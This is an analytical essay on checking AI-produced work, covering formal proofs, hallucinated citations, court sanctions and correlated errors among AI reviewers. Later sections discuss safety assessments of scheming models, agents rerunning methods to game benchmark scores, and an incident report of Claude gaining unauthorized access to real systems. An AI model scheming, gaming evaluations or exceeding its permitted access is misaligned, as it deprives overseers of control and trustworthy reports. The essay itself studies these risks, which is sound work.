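*Pre-QED* (2026) explains that the existing harness defines correct behavior for these proofs, so nobody wrote separate specifications. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that the fuzz tests were converted to formal specifications automatically. Claude therefore couldn't make its job easier by inventing a weak specification. The proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a typical program, and *Pre-QED* concludes that they need essentially no manual review.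 People still have to trust the harnesses, the exact theorem statements, and the model of the processor and operating system.

The harnesses had an advantage over new specifications because programmers were already using them. But they were designed to find crashes, and *Pre-QED* expresses doubt that they suit verification. They also contain mistakes. FuzzingBrain, a fuzzing project, audited 586 harnesses from 70 OSS-Fuzz projects and reported 53 violations of its quality criteria. Maintainers confirmed or merged fixes for 45 of them. The audit sampled OSS-Fuzz in general, so it doesn't give an error rate for the 239 harnesses behind the proofs.

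If a harness misuses a library and causes a crash, the proof can't succeed, and someone will probably investigate. But if the harness mistakenly never calls the dangerous part of the library, the proof may succeed easily without covering that part. To know what the theorem covers, a reviewer has to read the harness and see which functions it calls.

Even a good harness may check very little about a program's answers. A library for unpacking compressed files could return the wrong contents every time without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect. A proof that the program never crashes rules out a logic bug only if the harness includes an assertion that the bug would violate.

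Trying to write a proof can still expose bugs, whatever the final theorem covers. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a smaller case in which an Anthropic engineer had Claude formalize a software toolkit and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They call this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct. That distinction is sound, though their company sells verification services and so has an interest in it.

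For some programs, Anthropic and Theorem checked for more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to a published internet standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matched a formal description of CPython, the standard version. The proof didn't show that the description was accurate, so the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the disagreements were known edge cases.

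## How false citations pass from drafts into papers, databases and courts

A citation should let readers check a claim against its source. But an author can copy a citation from another paper's reference list, and it looks the same whether or not the author has opened the source. Misprints repeated from paper to paper show that researchers copied citations long before language models could write them.

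### Misprints that spread

Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, examined about 4,300 citations of a 1973 physics paper. They found misprints in 196 of them, but only 45 different misprints, and the most common appeared 78 times. Authors working independently would rarely make the same typing mistake, so most of those whose citations had misprints must have copied them.

A four-digit page number with one wrong digit has only 36 possible misprints (nine wrong digits in each of four positions), so the paper's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for the odds of an accidental match is too low. Coincidence still can't explain the pattern. If 196 misprints were spread evenly across the 36 possibilities, each would appear five or six times, but one appeared 78 times.

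Simkin and Roychowdhury then estimated how many authors had read the paper. They assumed that anyone who repeated a misprint had copied the reference without reading the original, and gave the first author to make each misprint the benefit of the doubt. With D distinct misprints among T in total, the share of readers is about

D / T = 45 / 196 ≈ 23%.

In a more detailed model, each new author either reads the original or copies the reference from an earlier paper, with a small chance of a new misprint either way. The model gives estimates of 17% to 22%, depending on the assumptions, and the paper's final estimate is about 20%.

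An author who copies a reference from elsewhere may still have read the paper carefully. Simkin and Roychowdhury consider this rare, because anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably notice the misprint. That argument is weaker now that a title search finds the paper even when the page number is wrong. Simkin and Roychowdhury also generously count anyone who took the reference from a trusted database as a reader. In *Theory of citing* (2011), they acknowledge that misprinted citations are not a representative sample, because the authors who make them are less likely to have read the original than citing authors in general. The misprints are good evidence that copying was common, but the 20% figure is a rough guess at how many citing authors read the original.

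A wrong page number can spread with little harm, because readers can usually still find the paper, but a wrong description of the paper's findings can spread in the same way. In 2009, Greenberg published a study of how a network of citations had turned a weakly supported claim into accepted fact. *Micropublications*, a proposal for recording the evidence behind biomedical claims, credits Greenberg with showing that such distortion is common. It separates a claim's warrant, which is the citing author's summary of the evidence, from its backing, which is the evidence itself. If fifty authors repeat a warrant without checking it against the backing, the claim looks much better supported even though nobody has added any evidence.

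### An audit of 111 million references

Language models add a different problem, the *hallucinated citation*, a reference to a work that does not exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to find out how many hallucinated citations reach the scientific literature. Three of their four collections contain preprints, which authors post before journal review. The fourth, PubMed Central, contains published biomedical papers.

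A program extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found 95.1% of the titles. A language model then removed references that didn't seem to be academic works, and the researchers improved the extraction of the remaining titles. This left 1.54% without a match, which the program searched for on Google Scholar.

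Not all of the remaining references are false, because some name real works that the databases don't list and the program misread the formatting of others. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at how the unmatched share changed over time. It was fairly stable until late 2022, and they treated that level as the ordinary error rate and counted only the excess as hallucinated. If 1.0% of a collection's references had no match before 2023 and 1.3% had none in a later month, the estimated hallucinated share for that month would be 0.3%.

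| Collection | References audited | Excess in August 2025 | Estimated hallucinated citations that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics, computing) | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central, 10% sample | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The steepest rise began in mid-2024. Assuming the trend continued after August, the researchers estimate 146,932 hallucinated citations in the four collections in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they examined one paper in ten and evidently scaled up the result. The annual figure therefore depends heavily on that sample.

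This method measures how many more references than usual have no match, but can't identify which ones are false. Other changes since 2022 could contribute. For instance, researchers may now cite recent work more often, before databases have listed it. But the excess is larger in fields and papers whose writing shows more signs of AI use, so language models are the most likely main cause. The estimate may also be too low, because the program compares only titles and therefore accepts a real title with invented authors. Zhao and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound.

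Researchers who checked references by hand also found an increase. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, confirmed three hallucinated references in a computing education conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings. They counted a reference only if it contained provably false details, such as an impossible page range. They also cite Sakai and colleagues, who found hallucinated references in 20 papers at language-processing conferences in 2024 and in 275 in 2025.

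Most affected papers contain only a few false references among many real ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with no match for up to a tenth of their references rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with no match for at least half rose by only 0.1. Spot checks are therefore unreliable. If one of a paper's 45 references is false, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a one in nine chance of finding it.

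Existing filters remove few false citations. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found that their rate of hallucinated citations had reached 4.5 times that of accepted manuscripts. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations pass moderation. The moderators don't systematically check references, so they probably rejected many of those papers for other faults.

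Most hallucinated citations appear to survive journal editing and peer review. The researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated citations were still there. The share for fabrications alone may be somewhat lower, because some unmatched references name real but obscure works that a journal has no reason to remove.

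### From reference list to search result

Google Scholar includes entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists, so a false reference in a published paper can become a search result. An author who searches for the title can then find the entry and conclude that the work exists. An automated reference checker can make the same mistake.

The audit is open to this mistake too. Its last step accepts a reference if Google Scholar returns a clearly matching record, or if several papers consistently cite a work with that title. The second condition keeps the program from rejecting some real works that never went online, but it also means that a fabricated title counts as real once enough papers have cited it. The audit can therefore miss the fabrications that have spread furthest. Checking references against other references is a form of local review, even across millions of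 papers. Zhao and colleagues separately counted references that match no real publication but already have an entry based on other papers' citations. These have increased steeply since 2024 in all four collections.

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such entry, a 2024 security paper's citation of an article on using thermal maps to detect malicious hardware. On Google Scholar, a consistent group of researchers cites the article, but its volume and page numbers don't match the journal's records for that year, and the journal's archive doesn't contain it. Xu and colleagues suspect it may be an internal or restricted paper, in which case nobody invented it. Either way, a checker that stopped at the Google Scholar entry would have approved the citation.

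One faulty tool can also give many authors the same citation error. Sixteen papers at three major AI conferences cite a real paper, *AugMix*, under the same wrong title. The "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers, gives that title, and the researchers say the button may be the cause. A reviewer who used it to check the reference would have seen the same wrong title.

Databases can also make correct references look false. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose listed authors seemed not to match the publisher's records. In 229, the largest group, the reference was correct in the paper but garbled in the publisher's data. A journal that automatically rejected mismatches would have accused those papers' authors unfairly.

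Language models may pick up false references from the papers they are trained on. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, found a fabricated reference that had already appeared in an early version of another preprint, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari concludes that a model probably learned the reference in training and repeated it. But an author could have copied it by hand, as the physicists did with their misprints, or an AI search tool could have retrieved the uncorrected version, and one example isn't enough to tell which happened.

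### A real source that doesn't support the claim

A reviewer can look up a cited work to confirm that it exists, but has to read it to check whether it supports the claim. Most automated tools check only that the work exists, and they don't catch every faulty reference. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested GPTZero, a commercial checker, on 467 faulty references from real manuscripts, and it detected 338 (72%). Their own system compares the title, authors, venue, year and identifier, but a reference can pass all of those comparisons even when the cited paper contradicts the claim.

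*BIBAGENT* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts citation errors into five kinds. The examples below illustrate them with a report that cites a clinical trial like the one in the invented hospital case.

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Attribution and traceability | The trial doesn't exist, or the report credits it to the wrong team |
| Citation validity | The trial exists, but the journal has retracted it |
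| Content misrepresentation | The report cites the trial for a 0.8% complication rate, but the trial found 8% |
| Scope extrapolation | The trial enrolled only adults under 50, and the report applies its rate to patients of all ages |
| Evidence characterization | Smokers in the trial had more complications, and the report claims that smoking caused them |

A checker works down the list and stops at the first failure, since nobody can judge the content of a trial they can't find. Looking up the title helps only with the first kind of failure. For the last two kinds, the reviewer also has to understand the trial's design, because every number in the report may be correct.

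Citations of real works that don't support the claim appear to be much more common than citations of invented works. According to Li and colleagues, a 2024 study by Sarol and colleagues found that 39% of a sample of biomedical citations were inaccurate, and earlier manual audits found misquotation rates of 10% to 25%, depending on the field. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for invented works in PubMed Central is 0.27%. The studies define errors differently, so the ratio between their figures means little, but the gap is very large. Some of the manual audits long predate language models, so people made many of these errors without them.

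Li and colleagues' own system first searches the cited paper for relevant passages, then has a language model read more closely where the answer is unclear. They report that it detected every miscitation while using 79.4% fewer tokens. Another language model wrote the 6,350 miscitations in their benchmark, which span 254 fields, to fit the five categories. As with the judge in Singh and Pawar's experiment, the detection rate means little unless a journal also knows how often the system rejects good citations. The generated errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, as planted errors were in the mathematics experiments.

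The system can't open the many papers that are behind paywalls, so it infers what they found from freely available papers that cite them. This may be better than no check, but Greenberg's finding matters most here. If many authors have copied the same distorted claim from one another, their agreement will make the distortion look confirmed. A reviewer who needs to rely on the claim should obtain the original paper.

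The same two checks apply to deep-research agents, which search the web at length and write reports with links. An agent can link correctly to a page it has opened and still misdescribe it, and a reader who clicks the link learns only that the page exists. Invented references in papers kept increasing through 2025, even as these tools improved. Zhao and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both suggest that research agents contributed to the increase by producing references with less human attention. Neither study recorded which tools the papers' authors had used, so this is a guess. Zhao and colleagues say that reliably detecting real citations attached to claims they don't support is an open problem.

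### Why authors and reviewers miss them

At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, three to five experts review each paper. GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted in 2025 and found 100 hallucinated citations in 53 of them. Ansari classified all 100. Sixty-six were entirely made up, and another 27 mixed real and false details, such as real authors with a title they never wrote. In four citations, the main fault was a working link or identifier that led to an unrelated paper, and in 29 this was a secondary fault. A reviewer who clicked such a link would see a genuine paper and might not compare its title with the reference.

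Ansari argues that the citations escaped detection because each combined several kinds of deception, and reports that all 100 did. But the coding procedure guaranteed that result, because Ansari, the only coder, gave every citation both a main and a secondary category. A simpler explanation is that reviewers didn't read the reference lists at all, which is probably what happened with at least one paper. It was published with a reference whose first author is "Firstname Lastname" and whose web address is "to be updated", errors a reader could catch without a database. The sample includes only accepted papers, so it can't show how many false references reviewers caught in papers they rejected.

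The survey in *GHOSTCITE* supports the simpler explanation. Xu and colleagues analyzed answers from 94 researchers. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a false one. Of all respondents, 91.5% held authors mainly responsible for accurate citations, yet 41.5% said they pasted reference data into their own papers without checking it. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 13 had cited AI-suggested papers they hadn't read.

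The sample is small, and people who care about the problem may have been more likely to answer. Respondents probably also exaggerated how careful they are, so the true figures could be worse. The paper also states that participants who used AI inserted invalid citations more often, but the survey recorded only what people reported about their habits, so it can't support that claim.

Checking citations takes time, and reviewers have little. Xu and colleagues used a program to check 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from AI and security conferences, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month searching by hand for the cited works. They confirmed that 739 citations, in about 1% of the papers, were invalid. The remaining 71% of the flagged citations pointed to real papers or to websites and similar sources. Some of the invalid citations appeared before ChatGPT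 existed, but the share of papers with at least one rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025.

An automated check at submission would be sensible, and 70% of the survey's respondents strongly supported one. It would give each author a short list of references to explain, which takes far less work than having reviewers look up every reference. People would still need to read the sources.

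### Two court cases

Lawyers have stronger reasons to check citations than reviewers do. They must certify that existing law supports their arguments, and the other side can gain by exposing a mistake. False citations still got into a brief in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025), a lawsuit against an insurance company in the federal court for the Central District of California. The court file contains the sanctions order and the lawyers' sworn statements, which describe each handoff.

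Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the plaintiff. An Ellis George partner, who was busy preparing for a different trial, used three AI research tools to help outline the argument. On April 9, 2025, he e-mailed the outline to K&L Gates without mentioning AI. Lawyers there drafted the brief, using citations from the outline and adding most of the others themselves. A K&L Gates partner commented on the draft but didn't check its citations, because he trusted his colleague's work and presumed that someone would check them before filing. The Ellis George partner assumed that someone had checked them, but apparently nobody at either firm had.

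The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to handle a dispute over which documents the insurer had to disclose. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases didn't exist. Wilner found the argument persuasive enough to look up the decisions behind it. He couldn't find one of the cases, and a long quotation from another wasn't in the published opinion.

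Wilner e-mailed the lawyers about those two problems. About two hours later they sent a new version that fixed both but left around half a dozen other AI errors in place. They wrote that the two references "were inadvertently included prior to filing". They had corrected only what Wilner noticed, without going back to the outline, where the problem began, or checking the other citations. Wilner learned about the AI use only after ordering them to explain under oath.

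Wilner struck the briefs, denied the plaintiff's requests in the dispute and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. Some of the invented quotations had stated the law more or less correctly, but he called this "a pretty weak no-harm, no-foul defense". He also wrote that the false material had almost ended up in a judicial order.

False citations ended up in a Georgia trial court's order, as Watkins (2025) describes in *Shahid v. Esaam*, an opinion for the state's Court of Appeals. A woman had asked the trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband hadn't tried hard enough to find her before giving notice of the case by publication. The husband's lawyer filed a response that cited seven cases, none of which appears to exist. The court ruled against the wife in an order that relied on two of them. According to the order, the husband's lawyer had prepared it.

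The false cases now had a court's authority behind them. When the wife appealed and pointed out that they didn't exist, the husband's lawyer ignored the point and filed a brief with 15 citations, 11 of them bogus. Seven of the bogus citations were to cases that don't exist, which a search for the titles would have revealed. The other four were to real cases unrelated to the claims they were cited for, so finding the problem required reading them. One was a divorce appeal that the brief cited for a ruling on notice by publication, which the case didn't address.

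Appeals courts normally presume that a trial court followed the law when they have no transcript of the hearing, as in this case. The wife overcame that presumption by showing that both cases cited in the order were fictitious. The Court of Appeals made no finding about who put them there, and it suspected but could not confirm that AI had written the filings. It canceled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined the husband's lawyer $2,500, the most the law allowed.

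## When several AI reviewers agree

The lawyers in the *Lacey* case each assumed that someone else had checked the citations. A company that uses AI reviewers can avoid this by having several of them check every report, since an extra review often costs very little. But an extra reviewer is useful only if it catches errors that the others miss.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of the errors in a set of reports. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But some errors are harder to spot than others, and reviewers who struggle with the same ones will miss them together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share that both miss:

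p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The correlation between the misses, ρ, is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the reviewers miss exactly the same errors. When each reviewer misses 20% of errors, the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so a correlation of 0.25 doubles the share of errors that both miss, from 4% to 8%.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss, if each misses 20% | Both miss, if each misses 10% |
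|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% |

Accuracy can matter more than independence. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors, with a correlation of 0.25 between their misses, let fewer errors through than two independent reviewers who each miss 20%.

AI reviewers can miss the same errors because they share training or inputs. Models trained on similar data in similar ways may have the same misconceptions. Even very different models may have no way to tell that an input is false if they all receive that input and nothing else.

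Suppose a pipeline's reports contain 1,000 errors, and 100 of them follow from false figures in notes that every reviewer receives. No reviewer can catch those 100. Each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the other 900, so it misses 200 in all, or 20%. Two reviewers together miss about 111. A third reduces the total to about 101, and adding more can't reduce it below 100. A developer who looked only at the misses would find a correlation of about 0.44 between any two reviewers and might blame the models, but another company's model would miss the same 100 errors if it received the same notes.

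In the trial example, the problem lies entirely in the shared input. Ten blind reviewers from ten companies could all approve the report, but their agreement would confirm only the multiplication, so a single grounded reviewer would be more useful.

Extra reviewers can also object to sound work. If two reviewers each independently reject 10% of good reports, together they send back 19%.

### Shared training

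Software engineers had a similar hope for programs. If separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on each result, the others should outvote a version with a bug. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with 27 versions of a program, which students at two universities had written separately from the same specification. Across a million test cases, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some parts of the problem were evidently harder than others, and different people made mistakes in the same places.

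Language models probably have more in common than those students did, since companies train them on overlapping text. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. Simple agreement is misleading here, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions. The researchers' measure therefore corrects for chance:

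(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

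Goel and colleagues compare this to interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. A simpler mechanism could produce much of the same result. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so if it shares a misconception with the model it is judging, it will mark the wrong answer as correct.

The same researchers found that models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable. If this trend has continued, newer reviewers make fewer errors, but a larger proportion of their errors are shared with other reviewers. The judges came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 generations, so the measurement needs repeating with current models.

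According to a summary by Gorbett and colleagues, Kim, Garg and colleagues found in 2025 that pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to 9.2% of the questions on the public leaderboard HELM and 17.7% on another run by the company Hugging Face. Models from the same family agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different families.

Large panels don't solve the problem either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models carried only about two votes' worth of independent information. When the scores of *n* judges are averaged, a common formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between judges. With a correlation of 0.25, nine judges are equivalent to three independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to slightly less than four.

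### Shared errors without a contradiction

Measuring these correlations normally requires the right answers, which a company doesn't have for new work. To detect at least some shared errors without them, Gorbett and colleagues paired claims with their opposites, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", so that exactly one claim in each pair was true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and a program can count these cases without checking which claim is true.

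This count is a minimum. In the paper's illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In six of those pairs, they also accept the true claim, and the contradiction exposes the error. In the other four, they accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip. No contradiction check can detect a shared flip, because the answers look just like correct ones.

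Shared inputs can produce the same pattern. Two reviewers who know only the extractor's note would accept the claim that fewer than 5% of patients had a complication and reject the claim that at least 5% did. They would be wrong about both claims without contradicting themselves or each other.

The researchers tested 15 models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. On three collections of claims, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to answer yes, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair both accepted were false. From the contradictions alone, the researchers could prove only that at least 2% to 11% were false. Finding few contradictions is therefore weak reassurance, especially if developers have trained the models to answer consistently. Such models rarely contradict themselves, so nearly all their remaining shared errors are flips.

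Choosing models from different families helped less than one might expect. The researchers compared probes, simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The table shows how often two probes accepted the same false claim.

| Type of probe and pair | Correlation between errors | False claims both accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
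| Mass-mean, different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic, same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic, different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn much more from testing a particular pair than from knowing which companies made the models. Accuracy also mattered more than family. Mass-mean probes jointly accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the models' own yes-or-no answers. Almost all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers.

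These models judged fixed claims in a single word, with extended reasoning switched off. Reviewers that reason at length or look things up may share fewer errors, but models that review another model's writing may share more. Even in this simple setting, the probes' confidence gave some indication of which agreed claims to check. Among the 10% of agreed claims on which the probes were least certain, 23% were false, compared with 10% of agreed claims overall.

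### Safety assessments built from AI research

Shared errors can do more damage when someone combines many AI-produced results into one conclusion. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine this problem in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend.

In one plan, each generation of AI agents helps to study the next. The agents run experiments and write papers, and people or other agents combine the results into an overall safety assessment. The assessment estimates the probability that the next generation isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If that probability is high enough, the new agents go to work and help to assess their successors. Because each assessment relies on earlier generations, one generation's mistake can affect every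 later assessment.

Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research, like the extractor, make mistakes rather than scheme. Many of these mistakes could go unnoticed because much of the work has no clear test. Nobody can safely put a powerful system in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so researchers run substitute tests, such as evaluations of honesty, and judge how much these reveal. If people tend to judge this badly, agents that learn from their approval will make mistakes that those people don't catch.

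Even if every paper is sound, whoever combines them can reach the wrong conclusion. In one example, agents have written ten papers, each with evidence that the next generation isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But they may all assume the same theory of how agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten fails.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the new agent is scheming, and each paper's result is three times as likely if it isn't scheming as if it is. Ten independent papers would multiply the odds against scheming by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, leaving about a 1 in 59,000 chance of scheming. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers would look just as favorable for a scheming agent. The chance of scheming is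 then about 1 in 11, and more papers that assume the same theory would hardly reduce it.

Readers may already give AI-written papers less weight because they know these papers contain mistakes. This protects them from some bad papers, though they also learn less from good ones. It does little to correct for the theory the papers share. Even if readers treat each result as only twice as likely without scheming as with it, ten papers they assume are independent would lower the chance of scheming from 1 in 2 to about 1 in 1,000.

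Human researchers make both kinds of mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI research may be harder to check. Training on human approval tends to remove the mistakes people notice and leave the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For instance, an agent might put the word "scheming" in a test file's name, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

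Agents' research may be more correlated than people's. Human researchers have different training and disagree about methods, but many agents can be copies of one model and may all prefer the same method. Agents can also produce far more papers than people can read carefully, and a larger body of evidence can contain more hidden connections. Research on very advanced systems may also come to depend on arguments that people can't follow.

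The evidence for these reasons is uneven. The experiments on shared training support the concern about correlation, but they tested short answers, not research. The concern about arguments nobody can follow applies mostly to future systems, and formal proofs would be a partial exception. Human scientists also pass on one another's mistakes, as the misprinted citations showed. The paper gives reasons to expect more undetected errors in AI research than in human research, but it doesn't measure the difference.

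Bowkis and colleagues add that alignment may not allow a second attempt. Science often corrects itself through later experiments and theory, which is how physicists came to abandon the nineteenth-century belief that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether. But if an overconfident assessment leads a company to release a dangerous system, the correction may come too late.

### Benchmarks and experiments as a reply

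One response is to give agents problems with measurable results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* with ten known faults in language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid another benchmark from them entirely.

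On the hidden benchmark, the highest-scoring method improved on the original model for all ten faults. The researchers argue that this kind of work avoids the danger Bowkis and colleagues describe, because it tests fixes against a benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person's judgment. They also found that agents working toward a single benchmark didn't produce a fix that worked elsewhere, which is a good reason to use several different tests.

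The agents' best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. But only the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores, and each of their results was the best of roughly 150.

Using benchmarks doesn't remove the problem of combining evidence, as this study shows. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, including how well it followed instructions. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. Each method passed because, with only 200 questions, a drop had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to count as clear. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but a drop in all ten suggests a real loss. The ten results aren't independent, though, because the methods were tested on the same 200 questions and started from only five models. Chen and colleagues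 acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but not smaller losses.

Much of the checking also relied on closely related models. The agents were built on Claude Opus 4.8, and the same model approved their code and made the final decision about suspected cheating. The search for cheating flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent reran the same method to get a better score by chance, and none of the 39 became a reported result. The true number could be higher if Claude missed some of the cheating. The agents' ideas were also very similar, as expected from the argument about correlated research. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique.

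Chen and colleagues note that their results may not extend to research that is hard to judge, and that new or rare faults may have no benchmark. A company also can't infer from better scores on ten known faults how likely its next model is to be scheming, which the safety assessment has to establish.

A broader reply, which doesn't depend on benchmarks, is that people should be able to judge a lot of alignment research about as well as they judge biology, because it is experimental. This is part of the case for plans like the one Bowkis and colleagues criticize, which they drew partly from one by Joe Carlsmith. Some results come with a score. Most scientific results don't, but researchers can repeat experiments and test predictions, and they often end up agreeing. In philosophy or long-range forecasting, they mostly have to think and argue, with less success. Companies also have commercial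 reasons to get better at evaluating science, because they want AI to do other kinds of it.

Agents that do experimental work well could then help improve the evaluation of everything else. For example, they could run many experiments on how people can supervise work they don't fully understand, using questions that experts can answer but the supervisors can't. They could also study models' internal activity for signs of deception. People would use the improved methods to judge research they can't test directly.

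This makes the problem smaller but doesn't solve the last step, which is turning the experiments into an estimate of risk. Running more experiments doesn't by itself reveal which assumptions they share. A method of supervision that works on questions with known answers may also fail on questions without them, where nobody can easily tell. Omissions are hard to check too, because people can assess a missing consideration that an agent points out but have much less to check when it reports that nothing is missing.

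### A safety report with parts withheld

AI companies already publish assessments that combine many kinds of evidence. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The case for the latter relies partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models, so a mistake about those models could carry over. The section also includes a review by Claude, but its agreement could give only limited reassurance because it shares training with the Anthropic models under assessment.

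An outside reviewer doesn't have that problem but still depends on what the company provides. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes read Anthropic's internal version of its risk report to write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They also thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment.

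Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested because they had seen examples that the company left out of the public version of its report. A hundred reviewers with only the public report would all have lacked those examples, so their agreement about the monitoring would have added little. If the risk is low mainly because the model can't do much, that conclusion may not hold for its successor.

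The METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, not the records behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers state that they changed none of their conclusions during that process.

Anthropic gave METR much more information for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), including extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models of July 2026 had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The two reviews cover different sections, so comparing them can't show how much the extra data mattered.

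Withheld material isn't always important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Public readers can't confirm this and have to rely on someone who saw the full material.

Gathering records for an outside reviewer can also reveal a gap in a company's own search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The scan relied on an AI agent's search and found three cases of Claude gaining unauthorized access to real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.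 The missed transcripts apparently weren't among the 141,000, so a second reviewer of the same files wouldn't have found them.

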